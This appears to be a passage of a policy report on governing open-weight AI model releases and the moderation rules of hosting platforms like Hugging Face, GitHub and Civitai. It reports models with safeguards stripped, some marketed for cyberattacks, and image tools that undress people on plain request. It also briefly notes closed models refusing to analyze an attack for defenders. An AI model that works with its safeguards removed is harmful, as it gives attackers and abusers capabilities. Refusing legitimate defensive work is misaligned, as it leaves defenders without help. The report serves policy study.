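TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists the familiar weaknesses of open models' safeguards, but also criticizes closed models because outsiders cannot easily inspect or adjust their safeguards. The framework is not binding, but in a television interview reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng calls it a yardstick that regulators can use to judge companies. The interviewer describes the framework's red lines for open models as rules about downloading and using them. Such rules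 could restrain Chinese users, but a release policy has to restrain the developers who publish the models.

The Commerce Ministry's draft export controls of October 16 come closer to doing that. They list 23 AI technologies, some involving models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The exemption seems to protect old releases better than new ones, since the weights of an unreleased model are not yet public. If so, a developer whose model used a listed technology would need at least a simplified license before first uploading the weights.

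That would give China a form of review before publication, though its main purpose would be to control technology exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, so the draft has not stopped releases of frontier open-weight models.

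Some Chinese scholars want to go further. In May, at a meeting organized by the Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of rules. Developers would register ordinary open-source technology, submit frontier technology to a security assessment and export controls, and in principle not publish technology that bears on national security. Huang Li would ban the release of any model whose weights could help people work out how to make biological or chemical weapons. Neither proposal is law, but Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* points out that Beijing could already have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, and infers that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable.

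| Clause | EU AI Act | US export controls | China's October 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | General-purpose models offered in the EU | Unpublished technology; most published material is outside | 23 AI technologies |
| Test | More than 10^25 calculations, or designation | The government sees a security risk | The technology is on the list and not already public |
| Decision-maker | The developer, under the Commission's supervision | The Commerce Department | The Commerce Ministry |
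| Conditions | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports | A license | A license, simplified for open source |
| Timing | Before release and afterwards | Before export | Before export |
| Enforcement | Fines | Civil and criminal penalties | Penalties under export law |

The merged policy needs a test of whether a model stays below a fixed red line after someone has retrained it for harm, and none of the three contains one.

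### Whether the norm or the law should come first

People who want a voluntary norm before a law can point out that nobody knows where to set the limits. NTIA warned that restrictions based on specific benchmarks could miss important risks. Its example was sexual images of children and non-consenting adults, which people make with models far smaller than the ones the government was considering. A voluntary policy is much easier to correct than a law. Project Zero has changed its deadlines several times as it learned how vendors and attackers behaved, without needing a legislature's permission. A bad law might send users to developers in other countries before it could be fixed.

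Law is not always more durable, either. The Biden administration's rule on closed weights lasted four months and never took effect.

The opposing argument is that companies will follow a voluntary policy only until it puts them at a disadvantage. DeepSeek's policy disappeared from its website within about a day, and anyone who had relied on it had no recourse. More importantly, one refusal can cancel most of the benefit, and the developer most likely to refuse is the one that expects to gain the most users by publishing while the others wait. The threat of expulsion from a voluntary agreement would not deter a company that never joined. Competitors that agree to hold back their products may also breach competition law, so they might need legislation before they could safely sign such an agreement.

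This second argument is stronger for the waiting period, and the first is stronger for the test. Governments could require developers of the most capable models to test retrained versions and publish the results, without yet setting the score that would bar release. The EU is already close to this. Meanwhile, signatories could try out red lines and holds of 30 or 60 days, and record how many flaws vendors fix during the holds. If the holds worked, legislators would have a tested rule to copy. In biology, the first clear failure could be a pandemic, so a legal ban on releasing models that cross a red line there should not wait for complete evidence or depend on the trial.

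Any binding rule would need both the US and Chinese governments, because the fastest developer to release among those refusing a shared policy could be in either country. Hedlin argues that the two governments would agree more easily if both countries had leading open-weight models, since each would then be giving up something comparable. Most of the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, so an American proposal to delay them could look like an attempt to hold back a competitor. Amazon's Ergo narrows that gap only a little.

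## How hosting platforms decide which models stay up

A developer that refuses to sign a shared policy still has to distribute its weights, and most developers do so through a hosting platform. The largest, Hugging Face, already removes some models. But it wrote its rules to address harms such as harassment, sexual abuse and malware, and they don't limit how capable a model may be.

### What a hosting platform does

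Researchers used to post trained models wherever they liked, and other people struggled to find or run them. Hugging Face, a New York company that started out making chatbots in 2016, collected them in one place. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) reports that the platform hosted over 300,000 models in August 2023. By September 2026 it hosted more than 3 million, according to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (*NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, 2026).

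The platform stores each model, along with its earlier versions, in an online folder called a repository. Users can search the collection, discuss a model with its uploader and see how often others have downloaded it. The uploader can also add a model card to the repository that describes the model's uses, limits and test results.

Uploaders can gate a model, requiring people to accept its terms and share their contact details before downloading it. Gorwa and Veale note that terms people click to accept generally bind them more firmly than terms posted on a site. But the uploader controls the gate, so it only helps if the uploader wants to keep some people out.

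Hugging Face works with the security company Protect AI to scan models for malicious code, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. The scan protects downloaders' computers from harmful files, but it isn't meant to detect whether a model could help downloaders attack other people's computers.

### Stored weights and running tools

People can also use many of the models on Hugging Face without downloading them, through small web applications called Spaces. Spaces run on the company's computers, and anyone can open one in a browser. When someone uses a Space that needs a lot of computing power, Hugging Face supplies specialized chips to run it.

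A platform that only stores weights can remove them, gate them or make them harder to find, but it can't see what people do with their copies. If it also runs the model, it could in principle screen requests and shut the service down, as a closed developer can. Running the model also makes it available to far more people, because they don't need technical skill or their own hardware to use it.

In practice the platform has less control over a Space than a closed developer has over its own service, because outsiders write the program and it can be almost any kind of software. A platform-wide filter would have to recognize requests and results in more than a million programs that handle them differently.

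Gorwa and Veale found that model platforms mostly fell into a gap between the laws on online platforms and the laws on AI. They argue, though, that weights can count as content if the model has memorized part of its training data. EleutherAI's GPT-J, for example, can reproduce at least 1% of its training data. Hosting a model that readily reproduced an illegal image might therefore be legally equivalent to hosting a compressed copy of that image.

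British counterterrorism law may reach further, because it covers spreading information that is likely to be useful to a terrorist. Gorwa and Veale think a language model that could rephrase a terrorist training manual would probably count as such information. The host's duty would then depend on what the model can do, regardless of what its uploader intended.

### The GPT-4chan decision

In mid-2022 Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, fine-tuned GPT-J on a published collection of more than 130 million posts from the "politically incorrect" board of the forum 4chan, which is notorious for far-right hatred. He connected the resulting model, GPT-4chan, to a chatbot that posted anonymously on the same board more than 30,000 times before he switched it off. He then described the prank in a video and uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where visitors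 could download it with one click or try it on the page.

A graduate student prompted the model four times with harmless tweets. One response was just a racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Several well-known researchers argued that the model was likely to cause harm and that testing it on 4chan's users had been unethical.

Hugging Face had no content policy. Its terms of service allowed it to remove anything it had concerns about, but gave no guidance on models. The company's small staff discussed the case on the model's public page, and after three days the chief executive, Clément Delangue, joined in. He called Kilcher's training and experiments "pretty bad and inappropriate", but was willing to leave the model up if Kilcher added more warnings about its limitations and disabled the features that let people run it without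 technical skill.

The platform's staff eventually decided to block all access to GPT-4chan. Some users disagreed, and one objected that "a model is a tool". Researchers could have used GPT-4chan to study how to detect hate speech, for example, and the platform couldn't know what each downloader intended to do with it.

Delangue's first proposal would have removed the tool for running the model but left the weights available. That was a sensible response to a hate-speech generator, since most people arriving from YouTube could not have run the model themselves. The same approach would work badly for a model that can break into computers, because the people with the skill to run it are the ones most likely to do damage.

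Staff objected to what Kilcher had trained GPT-4chan to write, not to its capability. GPT-J had the same underlying abilities and stayed available. Anyone who had downloaded GPT-4chan during the debate kept a copy, and others could have made a similar model from the same public materials.

### What Hugging Face's rules cover

Hugging Face published a content policy in August 2022, two months after the controversy. It had guidelines for comments and discussions, but for models and datasets it only invited feedback. A revision in June 2023 put all of these under one list of restrictions. *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) presented consent as the policy's core value and promised that staff would step into disputes between users "only when necessary".

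The current version of Hugging Face's content policy is dated April 10, 2025. *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a page from ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, lists no changes up to October 21, 2026. Most of the policy's restrictions depend on what an upload contains, whether the people depicted consented, or what the uploader made it for. For example, the policy prohibits sexual content involving minors and sexual content created without the explicit consent of the people shown.

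The hacking clauses in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* prohibit content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to" computer systems, and content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code. Read literally, the ban on generating malicious code could cover any strong programming model that does not refuse to write it. Hugging Face evidently reads the ban more narrowly, since it hosts GLM-5.3, which can build complete attacks.

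One clause does cover what a model can do, even if it was made for innocent purposes. Before uploading a model, users must take steps to minimize the risk that it "could be used to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material". ConductAtlas lists this as a duty of Australian users, and the clause does not cover hacking or biological weapons.

Hugging Face could still refuse a model because its capabilities are dangerous, but it has not committed to doing so. Its *Terms of Service* (2022) allow it to remove content "at any time, at our sole discretion". ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* adds that the company reserves the right to act on new risks outside its listed categories.

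Enforcement often starts with a report from a user. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a repository opens a public discussion, where the uploader can answer and others can comment. This works well for a broken file or a disputed license, but poorly for sexual images of the person reporting them or a model's unexpected ability to make weapons, because a public report draws attention to them.

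Staff can then make the repository less prominent, disable or remove it, or suspend the account. Uploaders who disagree can complain to the company or turn to a certified body that settles disputes out of court.

Hugging Face also enforces the licenses that developers attach to their models. In 2023 it removed a model that imitated the singing voice of China's leader, Xi Jinping, because the license of the underlying software prohibited political uses. Gorwa and Veale criticize such terms as vague, since much of what people made with the model would have been legitimate satire in many countries. But the same practice could help a developer restrict derivative models. If its license prohibited removing the safeguards, Hugging Face's policy would give staff grounds to take down copies that broke it, which they would not have under the MIT license.

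### GitHub, Civitai and ModelScope

GitHub, the main site for sharing software, also hosts AI models and tools. GitHub's *Synthetic media and AI tools* prohibits projects that are designed to make sexual images of people without their consent, child abuse material or violent extremist propaganda, or that encourage such uses. Staff consider a project's context, including how its makers configure and market it.

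GitHub's rules on hacking tools came out of a 2021 dispute over its removal of code that showed how to attack four flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email server program. Hacking groups were exploiting the flaws at the time. Security researchers commonly publish such code once a patch exists, and they were suspicious of the removal because Microsoft had owned GitHub since 2018. GitHub then drafted a rule against malware that supported ongoing attacks. After consulting users, it adopted a narrower rule that applies when attackers use GitHub's own servers to deliver malware, so code that could be used in an attack may stay up.

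Civitai, a platform specializing in image models, opened in late 2022 with almost no moderation. Its staff said they had copied their terms from other hosting services and that "none of us are lawyers". By mid-2023 it had banned sexual images of real people and was using Amazon software to check uploaded images. Moderators also reviewed new images from any model marked as representing a real person or a child. But uploaders did the marking themselves, so someone planning to make abusive images could avoid this review by leaving a model unmarked.

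In May 2025, under pressure from its payment processors, Civitai announced that it would ban all models of real people, which two years of criticism had not persuaded it to do. Users quickly organized to save the models, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that they moved more than 5,000 to Hugging Face.

ModelScope, Alibaba's platform, operates under Chinese law, which requires websites to delete prohibited information that users post and to report it to the authorities. This duty also concerns content, and it is less clear how it applies to weights.

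| Clause | Hugging Face | GitHub | Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models, datasets, Spaces and comments | Software projects, including AI tools | Image models and the images made with them |
| Test | Mostly content, consent and purpose | Purpose, marketing and use in active attacks | What an image shows, and whether a model represents a real person |
| Decision-maker | Staff | Staff | Staff, with automated image checks |
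| Conditions | Australian users reduce the risk of two kinds of illegal material | None specific to AI models | Uploaders label their models |
| Timing | Mainly after upload | Mainly after upload | After upload, with some images checked before they appear |
| Enforcement | Lower visibility, removal or suspension | Removal | Removal |

### The study of image-editing tools

In July 2026 the research group AI Forensics published *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), the most detailed test so far of how well Hugging Face's rules work. It examined whether Spaces had safeguards, whether the models behind them would undress a person in a photograph, and how many users wanted them to.

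To check for safeguards, the researchers collected the most popular Spaces in 14 categories on June 25 and used GLM-5.2 to review the code of those that produced images or video. Of the nearly 500 Spaces in the sample, only about 15 (3%) checked their output, and none checked the user's request or the uploaded picture. The output check was usually a free filter that blocks sexually explicit images.

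A Space without a filter is harmless in this respect if its model won't make such images, so the researchers tested the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces. They gave each one an AI-generated picture of a person and the same plain six-word request, without trying to trick it. Seven of the nine produced the requested image.

To measure demand, the researchers set up image-editing Spaces, which they did not advertise for sexual use. For a week they recorded what people submitted and returned an error message instead of a picture. After removing duplicates, they had 1,081 requests in 33 languages. They classified these with Google's Gemma 4 model and checked some of the results by hand.

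About 790 of the requests, or 73%, were sexual. Of these, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualize the person in the picture, and 95% of those people were women. Minors were the targets of 6.7% of the sexual requests, roughly 50 in a single week. Only 3.6% of all requests involved someone recognizable, so most of the targets were not celebrities. Some of the people pictured may have been AI-generated, but the researchers could not tell.

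Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a lower bound, because Spaces that advertise sexual uses would attract more such requests. That may be true of those Spaces, but it doesn't make 73% a lower bound for image editing across the platform. The experiment covered one week and only the researchers' own Spaces. People who got an error may also have reworded their request and tried again, and removing duplicates might not catch that. Even if the true share were half as large, this use would be hard to describe as a rare abuse of an ordinary tool.

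AI Forensics sent its findings to Hugging Face before publishing them. On July 30 Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to Delangue, in a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress. She asked him to tell her by August 20 how the company reviewed Spaces before they went public, how many it had found that could make such images, and how many it had removed.

The letter also cites what Hugging Face told the magazine WIRED. The company acknowledged a "gap" in the use of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering requests or scanning results across the whole platform was not technically possible, and Hassan asked whether the company had ever tried.

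The company's claim is plausible for the platform as a whole because Spaces vary so much, but that variety is a weak excuse for the most popular image editors. Hugging Face could require those to include a filter before it lends them chips or lists them in search results. The free filter some already use would miss things and block some legitimate images, but it would stop many of the most obvious requests.

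European law may soon require something similar. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved a ban on AI systems that are designed to make sexual images of people without their consent or that lack reasonable safeguards against it. The ban was due to take effect on December 2, once the Council of the EU had formally adopted it. It targets the developers and users of such systems, so a platform that only supplies the computers they run on might escape responsibility.

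### Models with their safeguards removed

Hugging Face's record on image models suggests that it mostly acts when someone sends it a list. In July 2025, reporters sent it links to models for making sexual images of celebrities, including some models based on pictures of the women as teenagers. It removed only some of the models and did not ban the most prolific uploaders, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Almost a year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found many more such tools, and most of the uploaders identified in the earlier investigation still had accounts.

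The same inconsistency appears with hacking. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July the platform held more than 6,500 models tagged as having their safeguards removed. In early October Hugging Face took down one of these, a modified copy of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had explicitly marketed for cyberattacks. Another modified copy from the same uploader stayed up behind an access gate, with a less explicit name. The uploader claimed that this second copy refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Models that other people advertised for attacks also stayed up, and Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed only one.

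The figure of 6,500, about 0.2% of the models on the platform, is a rough guide to the danger. It includes small models, many of which can't do much harm even without safeguards, and it leaves out modified models whose uploaders didn't use the tags. A count of the most capable modified models would be more useful, since any number of attackers can use a single strong model.

The October removal fits a rule against content "designed to" gain unauthorized access. A description that advertises attacks comes close to proving that someone designed the model for crime, but the removal of its refusals does not prove this. Staff can easily enforce such a rule by reading the description, but an uploader can also easily avoid it by changing the description without changing the weights.

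People who defend unrestricted models think the platform is right to leave most of them up. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing what he calls "censorship" from models, told Stokel-Walker that removing it only makes them answer questions. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports him saying that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that such models help professionals investigate flaws. In July, closed models refused to analyze the attack on Hugging Face, and its staff learned how much refusals can obstruct defenders.

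Woodward nevertheless sees a risk in offering these models to everyone. Determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but many less skilled people would not manage it, and the platform gives them models with the safeguards already removed. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits do not outweigh the risks.

Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how models refuse requests, told Stokel-Walker he felt "a bit torn". He favors a compromise in which researchers study ways to customize models without removing nearly every restriction. Gating could be another compromise if Hugging Face itself checked who applied. Security professionals could then get unrestricted versions of the strongest models, and those of smaller models could stay open to everyone. One leak would still make the gate ineffective, but casual users would no longer find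 the models with a simple search.

### Nvidia's purchase

Hugging Face will probably soon make these decisions under a new owner, because Nvidia agreed to buy it on September 2, 2026. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* reports a price of about $11.9 billion, plus up to $1 billion in shares to keep the staff. Together these account for the $12.93 billion that Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, announced the next day. The companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve it.

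Huang promised that Hugging Face would keep supporting open models "from every model builder" and that developers would not have to use Nvidia's chips. He listed safety and model evaluation among the things Nvidia could help improve, but announced no change to the content rules. Nvidia's money could pay for many more moderators and for tests of the most capable uploads, but as a chipmaker, Nvidia profits when more models are available.

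Asked about competition law, Delangue argued that Nvidia's acquisition of Hugging Face would spread power more widely, because closed services now hold so much of it. His answer, reported in Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal*, did not mention that Nvidia is the leading supplier of AI chips. Nvidia has also published more than 500 models on Hugging Face. If the platform removed a competitor's model on safety grounds, the competitor could suspect a commercial motive, as security researchers did when GitHub took down code that attacked software made by GitHub's owner.

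## Why hosting platforms have not adopted a release norm

In February 2024 the NTIA asked the public whether sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub should host models that fail safety standards, and who should set those standards. In its reply, Hugging Face wrote that "use and utility are contextual" and described its access controls and documentation rules, but answered neither question directly. GitHub (2024) argued that the evidence so far did not justify restricting open weights, and asked the government to explain what evidence would. Neither company has since limited the capabilities of the models it hosts. A narrow rule could avoid the practical obstacles to doing so, but the obstacles that come from the platforms' business and from the law are harder to remove.

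### Too many models to test

The number of public models on Hugging Face grew from about 2.1 million in October 2025 to more than 3 million in early September 2026, an average increase of about 2,600 a day. Nobody could run a test like OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss on all of them.

Most models on hosting platforms don't need a release norm. Hugging Face (2026) reported that about half of the models on its platform had fewer than 200 downloads and that the 200 most popular accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. But popularity is a poor guide to danger, because people mostly download small models. The median download in 2025 was of a model with 406 million weights, and GLM-5.3 has more than 1,800 times as many. A rule that covered only models near the frontier would fit the risk better and affect very few uploads. The review of evaluation practices by Paskov and colleagues covered 37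 families of open-weight models released over 16 months, or a little over two a month.

Hugging Face told the NTIA that it required documentation for any model with more than 10,000 downloads. This threshold makes sense for improving the documentation of popular models, but it would take effect too late for a dangerous one. GLM-5.3 had 94,403 downloads by September 2, at most eight days after its release, so it probably passed 10,000 within about a day. Interest in a new model usually peaks almost immediately, so a rule for frontier weights has to apply before the files become public.

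### General models and rules about purpose

Both companies judge a suspicious model mainly by what its maker intended. GitHub allows dual-use material for research and education but would not host a model that someone had "fine-tuned or otherwise modified for malicious ends". Hugging Face compares models designed for harassment or sexual abuse to malware. Such rules work for GPT-4chan but not for a model like GLM-5.3, which can build attacks even though most people use it to write ordinary software.

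A platform would need a rule about capability instead. In 2024 Hugging Face complained that there was no standard for weighing a model's risks and benefits, and GitHub wanted the government's standards and AI safety institutes to publish the "performance thresholds" that would count against open release. In November 2026 Tse and colleagues found that there were still no risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. The policies that Z.ai and DeepSeek helped to write or adopted that autumn are a start, but a platform that chose one would impose one competitor's rules on the others.

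Hugging Face also objected that a rule for the largest models would miss the most pressing harm, sexual images of real people, because small models can make them. That is true, but a platform can have one rule for image tools and another for frontier weights.

GitHub objected that a model's abilities depend on the software around it, so evaluators should test complete systems. This is a good reason to give the model tools during a test, but a weaker one for leaving the weights out of a rule, since they are the part of the system that an attacker can't easily make.

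### Modified copies that lose their terms

Some developers try to control what happens after release by adding use restrictions to the license. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found such terms for about a fifth of the models in its sample. Ordinary open-source licenses such as Apache 2.0 grant broad rights without conditions on use.

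*A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly license restrictions on harmful uses disappear as models are modified and shared again. The researchers collected records of 2,142,823 models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and used tags, model cards and repository names to find 1,033,781 links between a model and one derived from it. They identified 1,916 original models with such restrictions and followed 133,812 descendants for up to ten steps. A fine-tuned copy is one step from the original, and a compressed version of that copy is two.

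A program searched each license for prohibitions related to harms such as malware or surveillance. The team tested the program on 200 licenses that people had helped to classify. It found 91% of the licenses that contained restrictions, and 96% of the licenses it flagged contained them.

The share of descendants that still showed the restrictions halved every 1.31 steps. If r(h) is the share after h steps, the fitted curve is

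r(h) = 2^(−h/1.31),

which gives about 35% after two steps and 20% after three. Missing license information was the most common problem. Xu and colleagues also asked how often an outsider could work out from public records which terms applied. After one step the answer was 38% of the time, and after seven it was 9%. They call seven steps the "governance horizon", the depth at which the share first falls below 20%.

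Restrictions on Python software packages also weaken, but the decline levels off after about two steps. Each package lists the packages it depends on in machine-readable form, so the chain of dependencies stays visible. A fine-tuned copy inherits the original model's abilities automatically, but someone has to restate the license.

Few people use models seven steps from the original. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that only about 7% of downloads went to models modified two or more times, so the losses in the first step or two matter most. Xu and colleagues also measured only whether the terms were visible. A legal obligation can still apply after its notice disappears, although it is then much harder to enforce.

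License terms also disappear when programmers build models into applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li et al., 2025) found that programmers replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones in 35.5% of these cases. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) proposes that Hugging Face and GitHub display the licenses of everything an upload was built from and warn users when those licenses conflict. This would take little work, but it depends on uploaders declaring their sources, and only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face list their training datasets.

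Xu and colleagues simulated stronger measures. Under two of them, a model without a license inherited its ancestors' terms. The horizon stayed at seven steps when the platform applied either rule to fewer than half of the unlicensed models, and it moved reliably only with nearly complete enforcement. Many model families have no licensed ancestor to inherit from. A third rule required every model to declare a license and applied restrictive terms by default where there was nothing to inherit. At 75% enforcement, this rule moved the horizon to about 20 steps on average, though individual simulations ranged from 8 to more than 30.

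Better license records would do little about the most capable models, since several of them have permissive licenses with no use restrictions to preserve. The safety evaluation is a more serious problem. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that an evaluation covers one set of weights, and that a model that passes can have descendants that would fail. Platforms also cannot reliably recognize those descendants. Hugging Face told the NTIA that it had used a hash to check whether two models were identical, but changing a single weight changes the hash.

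Worst-case testing addresses much of this objection. If evaluators have already removed a model's safeguards and trained it for harm, their result estimates what models derived from it could do. A platform could accept the original model's assessment for most derived models and ask for a new one only when further training had made a model much more capable, as happened when Z.ai developed GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3.

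### Uploaders who go elsewhere

A developer that dislikes a platform's rules can use another platform, its own website or file-sharing software, which passes pieces of a file between users' computers without a central host. xAI released its first Grok model through file sharing in 2024. When Civitai banned models of real people, its users moved more than 5,000 of those models to Hugging Face.

The platforms' submissions suggest that this obstacle is smaller than it looks. GitHub argued that a file on the public internet is obscure by default and becomes widely available only when people can find it, which depends largely on platforms. Hugging Face similarly wrote that warnings, gating and removal could "drastically" reduce a model's availability. It added that people who share files directly can't easily attach corrections later.

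A platform's refusal to host a model would do less to limit its spread if it came from a leading developer than if it came from an unknown person. Moonshot or DeepSeek could announce a new model on its own site, and the press would report where to find it. An unknown person who has removed a model's safeguards has no such audience and depends on the platform's search page. To restrain the leading developers as well, Hugging Face and ModelScope would probably have to act together, since a Chinese developer turned away by only one could use the other.

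### Openness as business and belief

Hugging Face describes its mission as working to "democratize good Machine Learning", and many of its staff and users believe in it. The mission is also good for business, because each popular model gives companies another reason to use the platform. More than 200,000 companies already do, according to Huang. Alibaba's Qwen family alone has more than 113,000 derivative models there. A platform that delayed a major release would lose visitors on the days when interest in the model is highest. Hugging Face's next owner, Nvidia, also has a commercial interest in releases because it sells the chips that run the models.

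The company has not moved toward supporting limits. In its March 2026 review, it calls open models a foundation for "building, evaluating, and governing AI systems" and proposes no restriction on capability.

Hugging Face's idea of openness has never required giving every file to everyone. In 2024 it told the NTIA that access should reach many kinds of people, and that this was possible even if access was gated, for example by having an independent organization approve specific research projects. It also cited the limits it had placed on the use of GPT-4chan as an example of platform governance. A short delay for a few models would be compatible with those views. The commercial objection is stronger, because visitors would go to a competing platform that had no delay.

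### What the law asks of a host

American law gives platforms little reason to test the models they host. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, generally prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. It also protects a platform that removes material in good faith. The protection has exceptions, including federal criminal law and intellectual property, and courts have not settled how it applies when a platform runs a user's model and the model produces harmful output. But a platform that only stores weights can expect much the same protection whether or not it tests them, so paying for tests would do little to reduce its legal risk.

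The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to requiring action. A host is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but once it knows, it must quickly remove the content or block access. Governments may not order it to monitor everything. A host does not lose its protection merely by checking voluntarily, though this is a common fear. But if a check finds something illegal, the host must act, so a host that never checks has less to do. Being good at hacking also doesn't by itself make a model illegal content.

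The act places stricter duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, requiring them to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Huang puts the number of Hugging Face users at more than 18 million worldwide, so the platform would be below the threshold unless many people visit without an account.

Pressure on Hugging Face has so far concerned sexual images. Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, reports that Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for children, referred AI Forensics' findings to the European Commission, the French police's reporting service and the media regulator Arcom. In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee, Senator Hassan asks Hugging Face who is responsible for preventing misuse of a hosted tool: the platform, the tool's operator, the model's developer or another supplier. An American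 law in force since May 2026 requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, but it does not cover the models that make them.

Legislators could give platforms a reason to check by making legal protection depend on it. Under American copyright law, a host is protected from claims over its users' uploads only if it bans repeat offenders and removes infringing files when the owner complains. As a result, nearly every large platform has a system for doing both. A similar condition for frontier weights could require the host to obtain the developer's safety assessment, without making the host responsible for every misuse of the model.

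### DNA synthesis companies

Companies that make DNA to order faced a comparable problem. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* bought a short fragment of smallpox DNA by mail from a company that had not checked what it was. Three years later, five leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening procedure. They compare each ordered sequence with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins and check who the customer is. If a sequence matches, an expert decides whether it is harmless and may ask the customer about the work or refuse the order.

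The consortium says its members now have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. They joined without a legal requirement, partly because an attack using their product would have ruined the industry's reputation and brought regulation. The US government gave them an outside standard in 2010, when it issued voluntary guidance. In 2024 it told recipients of federal research money to buy only from companies that followed its screening framework. President Trump's May 2025 order on biological research required officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed that deadline.

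The screening was unreliable despite its high market coverage. In 2023, researchers at MIT, including Kevin Esvelt, sent 38 companies disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 shipped the DNA. Some companies may have been lenient because the buyer was a real biosecurity organization and looked respectable, but it did no laboratory work and had no obvious use for the fragments. Outsiders need to test screening that relies on each company's own diligence.

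The companies also had two advantages over a model platform. They could compare an order with a list, whereas nobody can recognize a dangerous ability by comparing a model's weights with a list of forbidden weights. Every order also came from a paying customer with a name and a delivery address, who could pay some of the cost of screening, while people upload models to Hugging Face for free, often under a pseudonym.

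### Preprint servers

Preprint servers publish scientific papers before peer review. The two main ones for biology and medicine, bioRxiv and medRxiv, check each manuscript within a few days. Staff and outside scientists look for plagiarism, work that isn't research, and papers that could endanger patients or the public if posted. They don't judge whether a paper's conclusions are correct.

This light review became stricter when the danger was obvious. In January 2020 bioRxiv posted a paper that suggested a suspicious similarity between the new coronavirus and HIV. Scientists found serious errors, and the authors withdrew it within days. bioRxiv added a warning to its coronavirus papers that they had not been peer-reviewed. It later stopped accepting papers that proposed COVID-19 treatments based only on computer predictions.

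A preprint server can refuse a paper fairly easily because the authors can still send it to a journal, which will review it properly. arXiv, the largest preprint server for computer science, relied on this outside review in October 2025, when a flood of AI-written submissions led it to require proof of peer review for survey articles and opinion papers. Its volunteers no longer had to evaluate those papers alone.

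Platforms could borrow this solution by asking for evidence that someone competent had assessed a model, but AI has no equivalent of the journal system. A developer can commission an assessment, as DeepSeek did from Concordia AI, or submit a model to a government institute, but neither option could yet handle every frontier release.

### GitHub's exploit rule and Civitai's card payments

GitHub's removal of attack code for Microsoft Exchange in 2021 shows the risk of acting without an agreed rule. The Vietnamese researcher Nguyen Jang posted the code in March, about a week after Microsoft released patches, and GitHub took it down within hours. The decision was defensible because tens of thousands of organizations were still vulnerable, but GitHub had no rule to cite when researchers suspected it of protecting Microsoft, its owner.

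The policy GitHub adopted in June, after consulting users on a draft, also softened the penalty. Even when attackers were using its servers to deliver their code, GitHub would usually put the material behind a login instead of deleting it, and the owner could appeal.

The consultation made GitHub's rule much narrower, but users accepted it and staff could apply it, since they can see whether an attack is using GitHub's servers. A platform that consulted its users about frontier weights should expect the same pressure to narrow its rule, because the people most likely to respond are those who want the weights.

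In May 2025, Civitai's card processor stopped serving it because the companies that handled its card payments considered AI-generated sexual content too risky. Civitai needed a new processor, and within days it banned models of real people, explaining that prospective payment partners required the ban. New laws against sexual deepfakes also influenced the decision.

Payment companies regulate content imprecisely. Two months later, pressure from them led the games site itch.io to hide all its adult games from search while it reviewed them, including many that broke no rule. Payment companies also have no expertise in hacking or biology. They have less power over Hugging Face than over Civitai because businesses pay for much of Hugging Face's service and Nvidia is about to own it.

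### What the other gatekeepers had

These cases have a few conditions in common, although only the DNA companies had nearly all of them.

| Gatekeeper | Number of firms | What staff check | Source of the standard | Who had leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA companies | Five founders, now most of the market | A list of sequences, and the customer | The consortium, then the government | Governments, as regulators and funders |
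| bioRxiv and medRxiv | Two linked servers | Visible risks to health | The servers, with journals to fall back on | Scientists |
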